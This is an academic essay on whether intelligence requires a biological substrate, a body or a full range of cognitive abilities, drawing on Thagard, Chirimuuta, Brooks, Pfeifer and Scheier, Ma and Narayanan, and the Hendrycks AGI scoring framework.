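Defenders of the capacity view also don't need the argument. It concerns building the *same* organisation in another material, whereas a language model is organised very differently from a brain. If there is more than one way to be intelligent, a silicon system could be intelligent without copying a brain at any level. Many objections to substrate independence are about the difficulty of copying a brain, so they don't rule this out.

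### Is multiple realisation common?

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that nature contains as much multiple realisation as Putnam supposed. As Seth reports, they count something as multiple realisation only if "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". A red umbrella and a blue one keep off the rain in the same way, so they would not qualify. Polger and Shapiro argue that human and octopus vision, which philosophers often cite as an example, does not qualify either. They use these doubts to defend a version of Place and Smart's view that mental states are brain states.

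By their test, the silicon brain is not a case of multiple realisation if its chips interact just as the neurons did, because it then performs the same function in relevantly the *same* way. Seth accepts that in principle a mind could therefore move to another material without multiple realisation, although he doubts that the laws of nature allow it. Even if multiple realisation turned out to be rare, that would not show that the material matters.

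The natural evidence is also one-sided, because evolution had only living cells to work with. The absence of silicon minds in nature is therefore weak evidence about what silicon can do. Machines are a better test. A mathematician and a language model that both settle open conjectures appear to do the same thing in very different ways. Polger and Shapiro could reply that "settling conjectures" is too broad a description. Piccinini similarly warns that a sufficiently general description will have many realisers, but only trivially. "Settling conjectures" does not seem trivial in this way, because very few systems of any kind satisfy the description, and one that does can be expected to settle further conjectures.

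If the view that mental states are brain states were applied strictly to intelligence, brain tissue would be part of what intelligence is, so nothing could be intelligent without it. A shortage of examples from nature cannot establish a requirement that strong, and only weakens one source of evidence for the second premise.

### The energy argument

In 2022 Thagard argued that philosophers had neglected energy. Turing machines, the idealised computers in the mathematical theory of computation, have no power supply, but brains and real computers need one. His argument is:

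1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material.
3. So information processing depends on the material, and substrate independence is false.

Thagard notes that the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses around 20% of the body's energy. Even so, its 86 billion neurons run on only about 20 watts. He cites an estimate that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, which is 25 million times as much as the brain uses and about as much as a nuclear power plant produces.

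He concedes that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry through from one premise to the next. He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. A letter's delivery time and the fuel used depend on whether it goes by bicycle or aeroplane, but its contents do not. Similarly, changing a computer's material can change its speed and electricity bill without changing its answers.

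The second premise also leaves out the effect of design. Thagard describes IBM's TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip (one whose circuits imitate some features of the brain). It has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. Enough of these chips to match the brain's number of neurons would use about 6 kilowatts. This comparison favours the chips, because real neurons have far more connections, but 6 kilowatts is still tiny beside half a gigawatt. TrueNorth is made of silicon like other chips, but it saves energy by keeping most communication local and sending signals between its artificial neurons only when needed. Much of the brain's advantage may therefore come from its organisation, which is what functionalists say matters.

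Energy can still affect what a system can do. Thagard points out that an animal that recognises predators too slowly will die, and that a robot that took a week to plan each step would be useless in traffic. But this practical requirement applies to intelligence only where time or power is short. Thagard concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, and he allows that engineers might build full artificial intelligence by ignoring how human minds work.

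### The cost of ignoring the medium

Chirimuuta builds on Thagard's argument and tries to explain why brains use so little energy. Someone signalling with a forearm, for example, could use a digital code and hold it either up or down, which conveys one bit of information. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm can convey four bits. The second code conveys more because it exploits how the arm moves, but it wouldn't work with a lamp that only turns on and off.

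A digital computer works like the up-or-down code. It treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and ignores nearly everything else about its material. This makes software portable, but it wastes most of the material's capacity to carry information. Engineers must also use resources to keep the ignored properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat does not corrupt the signals. In return, the computer gets much less noise and more precision.

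Chirimuuta argues that evolution could not have made the brain's functions independent of its material, because neurons use a lot of energy and nobody needed to move a brain's "software" to other hardware. Brains therefore came to exploit whatever properties living cells had, including chemical reactions that already served their metabolism. She calls a system *practically* medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for all its known abilities and people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources. Digital computers meet this definition, but she concludes that the brain probably does not, and that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is therefore not feasible.

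Chirimuuta reports a reply from Zoe Drayson, who defends medium independence. Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but argues that computation consists in implementing a formal system, which by definition is not tied to any material. Chirimuuta answers that nobody has shown that the brain implements a formal system. Neuroscientists' equations leave out most of the brain's details, and a simplified description of the brain is not a program that the brain runs. Even if the brain did run a program, that program might need a data centre the size of Asia. This answer works against anyone who thinks that a mathematical definition guarantees a working silicon brain.

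Neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a working model needs. Chirimuuta cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Many more results like this would weaken her case.

Her conclusion also applies only to human-like general intelligence, by which she means the full set of integrated human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's own methods. She explicitly allows that artificial neural networks may already have an alien form of cognition or intelligence. Her argument therefore supports a practical requirement for copying a human mind, but it gives no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent if it solves hard problems by other means, even if it relies on people for electricity.

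### Can brain function be separated from brain matter?

Seth makes a related claim about consciousness, which he thinks is a property of living systems only, though he allows that life need not be based on carbon. One can change a computer's hardware and keep its software, but he finds no such division in a brain, where electrical activity, chemistry and the upkeep of cells all affect one another. Some neurons, for instance, appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. If so, one cannot neatly divide their activity into signalling and maintenance.

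Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, reach a similar position, which they call biological computationalism. They think that brains compute, but differently from digital machines, and that, in their phrase, "the algorithm is the substrate". Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) sets out three differences. Biological computation is hybrid, because it combines separate events, such as the firing of a neuron, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It is scale-inseparable, because changing what happens in a cell's ion channels can change the computation the whole brain performs. It is also metabolically grounded, because the need to save energy shapes how the brain learns and what it can represent.

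Some animal neurons illustrate the first and third differences. Their voltage varies smoothly as they receive signals from many neurons that fire, but they never fire themselves. Milinkovic says that such a neuron can transmit more information per second than one that fires, while using less energy.

Experiments by Adrian Thompson, which Seth describes, are direct evidence that silicon can also compute in a way that depends on its physical details. Thompson used a computerised version of natural selection to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some circuits depended on how their components were positioned relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at the right room temperature, which Thompson tried to overcome by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. This supports Milinkovic and Aru's claim that their kind of computation need not be carbon-based. It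 also weakens any inference from a device's dependence on its material to what intelligence requires. One of Thompson's circuits could tell two musical tones apart, which a conventional circuit can also do, so one device's heavy reliance on its material does not show that every device must rely on its material to perform the same task.

Whether the brain's functions can be separated from its chemistry is partly an empirical question. Seth describes measures of whether a high-level description is "closed", meaning that knowing the finer details would not improve predictions based on it. Computers are closed by design, since a programmer can predict what a working program will do without tracking electrons. Researchers can apply the same measures to recordings of neural activity. If they found closure at the level of neurons, it would be more plausible that some other material could perform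 the brain's functions. If they found none at any level, it would be much harder to build a silicon copy of a brain.

Milinkovic calls energy limits "constitutive" of neural computation, meaning that they shape what the brain computes and not merely how fast. That could be true without making them constitutive of intelligence, just as a river may be constitutive of how a watermill works but not of grinding flour. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not shown why these features should be constitutive even of consciousness, since they may only be how consciousness happens to work in living things. Milinkovic and Aru say that digital systems can become more capable, but they doubt that greater capability will bring consciousness or a mind like ours.

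Other writers separate the two questions more sharply. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, reject substrate independence for consciousness and hold that only living bodies have experiences, yet their central example is a machine that mimics human emotion perfectly. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls ordinary software "immortal" because it can outlive any machine that runs it, and contrasts it with "mortal computation", which cannot be separated from its hardware. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, makes a related argument that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. This would rule out conscious software, but a program does not need to be conscious to find a proof. The argument would rule out intelligent software only if intelligence requires consciousness.

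Seth raises the possibility that certain forms of intelligence depend on patterns of organisation that only living material has, and that silicon might never imitate adequately. Michael Levin, for example, suggests that the active nature of living material gives it access to distinctive abilities. Living material would be a constitutive requirement for those forms of intelligence if silicon could not imitate the patterns in principle, and a practical requirement if imitating them took too many resources. Nobody has yet identified a kind of problem that living tissue can solve and no machine ever could. Even if someone did, it would show only that machines lacked one form of intelligence.

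Being organised like a living thing is also different from being made of biological material. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue that some electrically charged gases containing dust meet physical conditions for a minimal kind of autonomy, although they contain no biological molecules. So intelligence could require self-maintenance without requiring biological material.

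### A simulated storm and a calculated sum

Seth argues that even a perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, similarly argues that a computer can simulate cognition but not have it. He compares this to a simulated furnace, which cannot heat a real house.

The comparison with simulated rain or heating fails for many intellectual tasks. Rain has to be water, and heating has to raise a temperature, so a description of either is not enough. But a sum, a proof or a chess move is the same whether a person or a machine produces it. The calculator on a phone simulates a pocket calculator, but when it adds 17 and 25 it gets 42, and one can use the answer to pay a bill.

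Chalmers argues that having the right pattern of activity is what makes a system cognitive. He contrasts this with digestion. A computer could copy the pattern of a stomach's activity, but it would not be digesting because it would break down no food. Seth largely agrees with Chalmers about intelligence, but not about consciousness. He writes that because intelligence is broadly about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as real intelligence.

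Harnad's conclusion covers all cognition because he treats feeling as part of it. Anyone who separates intelligence from consciousness can accept that a computer feels nothing and still think it can work things out.

Another reply is that computation requires an observer to give its symbols meaning, so a calculator adds only because we interpret its symbols as numbers. Seth mentions a version of this argument. We chose to let the shape "42" stand for a number, but the machine's internal causes determine whether it reliably displays that shape after we enter 17 + 25. Whether its symbols could mean anything *to the machine* is a different problem, and replacing the silicon with another material would not solve it.

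Some intelligent activities have physical results that a simulation alone cannot produce. A simulated surgeon, for example, removes no tumour. But if engineers connect it to real instruments and it cuts in the right places, it has made real surgical decisions. It had lacked a connection to a patient, and the engineers supplied one without changing the material that makes its decisions.

The comparison with a storm does hold if intelligence means the ability to survive, as Bruiger proposes. A simulated bacterium may steer towards simulated food, but it doesn't digest anything or keep a cell alive.

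## Whether intelligence needs a complete agent with a body

In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot called the Solitary Fungus Eater, which collects uranium ore on a distant planet. It has eyes, a way of getting around and a computer for a brain, and its stomach turns wild fungi into energy. Everything it does, even thinking, uses energy, and it dies if its stomach is empty.

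*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of Pfeifer and Scheier's (1999) textbook on intelligence, explains why Toda wanted such a creature. Psychologists usually tested memory, perception or language separately, with narrow tasks such as memorising lists of nonsense syllables. Toda thought they would learn more by studying a whole system, even a simple one, that had to find its way around, recognise things, handle them and decide what to do next. Experiments on a single faculty easily leave out deciding what to do, because the experimenter has already chosen the task.

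Pfeifer and Scheier say Toda might not agree with their reading, and his aims were somewhat different. Hokkaido University's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* lists his 1961 paper as a model of human behaviour in an "unsophisticated environment". *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* (Toda and Miyamae, 1967) aims to study how people plan. The method was to work out the best possible behaviour for a very simple robot, compare it with what people do in the same game, and then gradually make the robot and its world more realistic.

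In the simplest game, the robot walks along a chain of forks. At each fork there is a probability $p$ that one branch holds a piece of ore and the other a fungus, and otherwise both are empty. A fungus provides enough energy for $a$ steps. Eating one means giving up a piece of ore for $a$ more steps, which offer $pa$ pieces on average. If $p$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 3, the robot gives up one piece for an average of 0.6, so it should never eat. If it starts with enough energy for ten steps, it will collect about two pieces and then run out of energy. If a fungus provided ten steps, the robot would gain the chance to collect two pieces on average for each one it gave up, and a robot with a long life ahead should stock up on food first.

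The Fungus Eater therefore values survival only as a way to get more uranium. If intelligence were the ability to survive, as Bruiger proposes, the robot that starves would count as less intelligent for making the right decision.

### The four parts of a complete agent

Pfeifer and Scheier took the Fungus Eater as their model of a complete agent, which has four properties:

- It is embodied, meaning that it is a real physical thing, subject to forces, wear and damage.
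- It is situated, meaning that it learns about its surroundings only through its own sensors, without a person feeding it information.
- It is autonomous, which here means free from outside control, whether or not its goals are its own.
- It is self-sufficient, meaning that it can keep itself going for long periods, including by finding its own energy.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who is trying to control the agent. Parents can influence a child more if they know what the child thinks and feels, and the same goes for an engineer and a robot. A robot that learns from its own experience becomes harder to predict, and so more autonomous. The Fungus Eater has to be autonomous because it is too far away for anyone to steer.

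A robot that runs off a power cable is not self-sufficient, and one with a battery and a charging station may not be either, because it cannot do its job while it is charging. Pfeifer and Scheier therefore also define self-sufficiency as the ability to avoid irrecoverable deficits. Suppose people leave six empty cans an hour around an office, day and night, or 144 a day, and a robot collects ten an hour while it is working. If it charges for eight hours a day, it can collect up to 160 cans in the other 16 hours, so it keeps up. If it spends one whole day charging, 144 cans pile up, but it can clear them in nine days by collecting an extra 16 a day. If its battery ages until it needs 12 hours of charging a day, it can collect only 120 cans a day, and the deficit becomes irrecoverable because the pile grows by 24 cans a day.

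By this definition, the last robot is not self-sufficient even if its battery never runs out. So whether a robot qualifies depends partly on the job its designers gave it. Pfeifer and Scheier add that a self-sufficient agent in a changing world must be adaptive, which is how they connect completeness with intelligence.

Completeness would be a very strict requirement for intelligence. A newborn cannot feed itself, and a patient on a ventilator would soon die without other people and a power supply. Pfeifer and Scheier themselves say that no agent is totally autonomous.

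### How a research method became a condition

Pfeifer and Scheier mostly discuss complete agents to advise researchers on what to study and build. But they also call the idea that intelligence can emerge *only* from embodied agents one of their field's "fundamental assumptions". Researchers can use this assumption to decide where to look, but research that starts from it cannot also count as evidence for it.

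The two claims appear together in later work. In *Interacting with the real world*, Pfeifer and Gomez list the complete-agent principle as a statement about which agents are "of interest", but they write in their abstract that research has shown that "true intelligence always requires" interaction with a physical and social environment. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) state the principle as a rule that designers must think about the complete agent behaving in the real world. In their preface, they describe embodiment as the idea that intelligence requires a body.

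The method of studying complete agents understandably turned into the claim that intelligence requires one, because studying parts in isolation had often gone badly. Pfeifer and Bongard describe how researchers in computer vision wrote elaborate programs to analyse still photographs. A creature that can move its head has an easier task, since nearby objects shift more across its view than distant ones. Pfeifer also recalls a robot that served him coffee in 1999. Its engineers had developed its movement planning separately from the rest, and it received no sensor feedback while carrying out a planned movement. It gripped the cup slightly wrongly and almost broke the tube of the coffee machine.

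These cases show that researchers can misunderstand a part, or design it badly, if they ignore the whole. But the cases don't show that the part can do nothing on its own.

Pfeifer and Bongard's best examples are of what they call "morphological computation", which they define as processes that the body performs and that the brain would otherwise have to perform. The passive dynamic walker is a pair of mechanical legs with no motors, sensors or computer. It walks down a gentle slope in a surprisingly human way because its legs swing like pendulums and its feet have the right shape. If the slope changes, it stops working. A later version, Denise, has motors at the hips and can walk on flat ground.

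By that definition, though, the brain could perform them. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, similarly concludes that different kinds of computation, including mechanical and digital, are equally powerful in principle, but that some problems are much easier to solve with one kind than with another. Good legs can therefore greatly reduce the computing needed to walk. This supports a practical requirement for a body, but only for tasks such as walking.

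There was less evidence connecting bodies to more abstract thought. According to Science News' *To have a sound mind, a brain needs a body*, Pfeifer and two colleagues acknowledged that relatively little work had examined how the connection between brain and body shapes behaviour and brain processing. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, again present robots mainly as a way to gain insights into cognition that would otherwise be hard to obtain.

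### Brooks's argument from evolution

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known argument that AI should start with bodies. AI researchers had mostly written programs that manipulated symbols, and relied on people to interpret the symbols. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, instead proposes the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. The system should get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count.

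Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so it moved off when anyone approached. The middle layer sent it in a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and the top layer made it head for distant places. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry, followed moving objects without hitting them, using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks thought robots could often do without a detailed internal model because "the world is its own best model" and a robot can look again.

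He supported this approach with a timeline. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, so 84% of the history of life passed before vertebrates appeared. He dated humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

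How long a step took in evolution is weak evidence of how hard it would be for an engineer. Evolution had no goal of producing mathematicians, and a step may have taken a billion years because nothing favoured it earlier. Brooks also considers a rival explanation, that progress sped up because symbols had evolved, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols. He answers that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. But the robots were moving around rooms, the kind of task where one would expect his approach to do best.

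In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a robot that would learn to think by building on its bodily experiences to perform increasingly abstract tasks. Researchers found this approach much harder to apply to language and reasoning than to movement.

Language models have since become good at proving theorems without first learning to move around a room. Brooks may still have been right about which abilities are harder. Ma and Narayanan mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and mathematics are easier for computers than grasping an object. But Brooks was wrong if he thought that every intelligent system must acquire these abilities in the order that they evolved. Intelligence may still causally require bodies, but people have met that requirement for the models.

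### The argument from meaning

A second argument for bodies concerns what words mean to the system that uses them. In 1990 Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar word leads to other unfamiliar words, and the learner never gets off the merry-go-round. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and people have used it to argue that intelligence needs a body:

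1. An intelligent system's symbols must mean something to the system itself.
2. Symbols cannot get all their meaning from other symbols.
3. So some of the system's symbols must be linked to things outside the symbols.
4. Only a body that senses and acts in the physical world can provide this link.
5. So intelligence requires a body.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

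A current language model could give the woman on the island sensible advice, because it was trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. The example would then no longer show a practical failure, but the dispute about meaning would remain. Bender and Koller could say that the advice is useful because the people who wrote that text knew what a bear was, and the woman knows too.

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body. They consider four characteristics of intelligence. Prediction needs no grounding, as language models have shown by predicting text so well. Motivation does need it, because a system that only knows which symbols tend to follow which has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. To understand causes, a system must be able to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it must be able to tell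 better results from worse ones and get more of the better ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go could do all of this without bodies.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* supports its claim about embodiment better than its claim about grounding. Since the paper treats the four characteristics as sufficient for intelligence, a single bodiless system with all four would show that intelligence doesn't need a body. To show that intelligence needs grounding, the paper would have to establish that nothing could be intelligent without the characteristics that depend on grounding. It says only that prediction alone would not satisfy any of five established definitions of intelligence.

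### Can a digital environment provide meaning?

Ma and Narayanan consider a symbol grounded if it has a consistent, causal link to something outside the system of symbols. Some symbols for digital things clearly meet this condition. If an AI agent deletes a file and then lists the contents of the folder, the file no longer appears. The agent can also be wrong about whether a file exists, in which case the computer returns an error. Its word "file" is therefore linked to files about as directly as a gardener's word "spade" is to spades.

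In some subjects, the symbols don't refer to anything physical. A chess bishop is whatever moves diagonally under the rules, so someone who has only played on a screen knows what a bishop is. Mathematics is much the same. When the proof checker Lean rejected a step in one of Claude's proofs, Claude received a correction that did not depend on its own opinion.

Words such as "lemon" and "heavy" are harder. A digital agent is connected to lemons through photographs, measurements and what people have written. People also learn about some things indirectly, and everything we know about the centre of the Sun comes from instruments and calculation. But a person who reads that the Sun's core is dense has already lifted dense things. The disagreement is about whether some of a system's concepts must start from direct physical contact, or files, images and error messages can serve instead. Ma and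 Narayanan report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think even models trained only on text can refer to things in the world. Ma and Narayanan take no side, because if text alone could provide grounding, a body would be even less necessary.

Ma and Narayanan's main example is less purely digital than they suggest. They imagine a language model that earns money on the internet by fixing code and selling small programs, while a helpful person who contributes no ideas transfers the money and passes identity checks for it. But money has value only because people want things, and Ma and Narayanan say elsewhere that an agent's reward must be grounded in "real-world utility". The example illustrates an agent that has no body but is connected to people who do. It doesn't show that a digital world cut off from the physical one could give an agent the same concepts. They also assume that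 computing and energy are free, so the agent never has to be self-sufficient.

Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that digital signals carry too little information to stand in for reality. They reply in part with the sampling theorem, by which measurements taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct it exactly. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, and a compact disc stores 44,100 measurements a second, so it can capture everything audible. The theorem resolves the worry about digitizing continuous signals, but a perfect recording of someone riding a bicycle still won't teach a listener to balance. Ma and Narayanan concede that bodily experience may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition, but reply that intelligence doesn't need it. They also expected artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies,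 but in mathematics that did not happen.

It is also unclear what counts as having a body. Brock points out that every form of intelligence has to run on something physical, so "embodied" must mean more than having hardware. Ma and Narayanan answer that the hardware can be swapped without changing the result of a computation. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that bodies matter because living things must constantly work to keep theirs intact, not merely because they have bodies or move them through space. It argues that choosing an action in physical space is no different in principle from choosing one in an abstract space such as language. The requirement would then be self-maintenance, which a robot with arms and legs could lack as completely as a server does.

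### Agents without bodies

Some writers take a position between Brooks's and Ma and Narayanan's. They think an intelligent system must be a whole agent, but that software can be one. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni was willing to study complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Experiments with software are cheaper and require less expertise than experiments with robots. Like most of what Pfeifer and Scheier wrote, Etzioni's argument is about research methods.

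In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) holds that software with no physical body can be intelligent, but only if it is an autonomous agent coupled to its environment. Such an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because the person running it is the one who acts. Franklin's program Sumpy moved between directories in a computer's file system, compressed some files, backed up others and paused when the computer was busy. Another, Virtual Mattie, organised seminar announcements by email.

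Franklin's condition that an agent pursue its "own" agenda does not require self-chosen goals, since a designer can build the agenda in. The condition is also easy to meet, since he counts a thermostat as an autonomous agent. Intelligence typically needs much more, such as memory, planning and learning.

By this standard, an AI agent such as Claude Code qualifies because the results of its actions affect what it does next. A language model that stops after answering one question looks more like the payroll program. This is awkward because the same model, with the same weights, could do both jobs. If it solves a hard problem in a single reply, it is strange to say that it would have been intelligent only if someone had connected it to a file system. A person can also work out a proof with her eyes shut, taking in nothing and affecting nothing until she has finished. Systems often discover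 their mistakes through feedback from an environment, so Franklin has identified something very useful for intelligence, but he gives less reason to think that a system stops being intelligent whenever the feedback stops.

### People with missing or lost bodily functions

Both views accept that people whose bodies work differently can be intelligent. Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues cite, learned in 1963, at 21, that he had a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He was already using a wheelchair when he did his most famous work, on radiation from black holes, in the 1970s. He lost his voice in 1985 and later selected words on a computer by twitching a cheek muscle. He relied on nurses day and night. Hawking was far from self-sufficient in Pfeifer and Scheier's sense, but nobody thinks he became less intelligent as he needed more help.

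Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people awake but able to move little except their eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir in this condition by blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. In 2008, Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested ten locked-in patients with questions they could answer with their eyes, and found that cognitive abilities could survive largely intact and that problems mostly reflected damage outside the brainstem.

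Some patients lose even the ability to move their eyes. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man in this state who learned to spell words by changing the activity of his brain cells. Electrodes recorded the activity, and a computer turned it into a tone he could hear. He spelled about one letter a minute, and sometimes asked for particular meals. Before surgeons implanted the electrodes, he had no reliable way of acting on the world, but he must already have had the intelligence that the implant let him show.

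These cases refute the claim that being able to move, speak or look after oneself is part of what intelligence is. But someone who thinks intelligence needs a body can fairly reply that all these people developed in living, sensing bodies. Hawking had two decades of ordinary movement before his illness, and Bauby could still see and hear. Their cases involve losing the ability to act, so they provide little evidence about whether someone could become intelligent without ever having had a body.

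Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that people born with no arms or very short ones recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as well as other participants did across eight experiments. If we understood other people's movements by silently imitating them in our own motor system, as some theories hold, these people should have done worse.

Language can convey a lot about an experience someone has never had, such as colour to a person born blind. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind and sighted adults often disagreed about the colours of particular things, which sighted people can learn by looking. Yet blind participants understood as well as sighted ones that two lemons are likely to be the same colour while two cars may well not be, and they gave similar explanations.

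Neither arms nor sight is even a causal requirement for human intelligence, but a person may still need some limbs or senses. People born blind still hear and touch things, and people born without arms still see and move. There is no human case of development without any bodily experience, and creating one would be unethical. Machines are the only available test, though an imperfect one because they learn from people.

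### What machines learn from text, video and practice

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how language models and people rated about 4,400 words on properties such as pleasantness, how strongly people experience the thing through smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models' ratings were most like people's for properties involving neither the senses nor movement, less so for sensory properties, and least of all for those involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual properties.

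We would expect this pattern if text conveys some aspects of experience better than others. It also resembles the findings about blindness, where missing a sense left gaps in people's knowledge of particular things without making them less intelligent. The models in the study are now old, and someone who rates "kick" a little oddly may still know what happens to a kicked ball.

Claude's results in late 2026 show how far a system can get in a subject where bodily experience offers little help. The invariant subspace problem concerns infinite-dimensional spaces, which no mathematician has physically experienced. People may use images from ordinary space to think about them, and a model can learn those images from their writing. Ma and Narayanan also cite evidence from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models form internal representations of space and time. Reasoning about a space, however,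 is different from making a physical judgment, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door.

A system may be able to learn a good deal of everyday physics just by watching. In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a system that had learned only by predicting missing parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing while hidden behind a screen. The system was reliably worse at predicting the impossible clip, as expected if it had learned that hidden objects still exist. Language models that accept video did little better than chance. These results support Ma and Narayanan's claim that a system can acquire physical intuition without a body, and suggest that the language models had difficulty because they learned mainly from text. They also weaken Ma and Narayanan's concession that a body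 may be the only workable way to acquire that intuition.

Moving objects is harder to learn by watching. Brooks recently wrote that embodied AI is "having its moment in the sun" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), and some of this work shows what physical practice adds. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, was trained first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. After that, it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. It could not have learned how an arm responds to commands from the internet video alone.

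Practice can help even more when the robot learns from its own mistakes. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. When the robots learned from their own attempts and from people's corrections, they got more than twice as much done on some of the hardest tasks and failed about half as often. This is good evidence that a body is a practical requirement for learning such skills. But each learner doesn't need its own body, because once one robot has practised, its makers can copy the resulting weights to a computer with no arms. The copy couldn't make coffee, but it would still have whatever the first robot had learned about how coffee machines behave.

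## Whether intelligence needs a full range of abilities

Pfeifer and Scheier's complete agent is a whole creature, however little it can do. A system can also be complete in the sense of having all the main cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. *E. coli* is complete in the first sense but has almost no intellectual range. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence entirely by the range and level of a system's abilities. It uses a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself, and says such a system could arrive before or after AGI.

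A full range of abilities is a more plausible requirement for *general* intelligence than for intelligence. A sprinter who has never thrown a javelin is not a decathlete, but she is still an athlete. A gap in a system's abilities may show that it lacks general intelligence without showing that it lacks intelligence. The second conclusion would follow only if all intelligence were general. Someone might argue that it is, because very narrow skills often turn out to be tricks. But then the objection is to the trick, and a system with broad abilities can rely on one too. Block's lookup table could talk about anything, and he still thought it no more intelligent than a toaster.

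### Turning completeness into a score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. To decide which abilities count, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and a single general factor at the top. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and based ten domains on the rest. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

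| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

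Retrieval covers how fluently a model uses what it learned in training and whether it makes things up. Storage covers whether it can learn something new and keep it. To test storage, testers turn off external tools such as internet search. They might teach a model a made-up cipher, or tell it always to use the Oxford comma, and then check whether it remembers in a new session after several days' worth of other experience. Neither model scored any points on these storage tests.

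The mathematics tests stop at university level, so GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025. A model that went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis would gain no points for it. This is reasonable in a measure of breadth, but the total can leave out a system's greatest strengths.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing lacks something constitutive of general intelligence. His illustrative weights, based partly on how closely each ability tracks the general factor in people, range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Oddly, memory storage gets only 7%, so GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64% under his weights.

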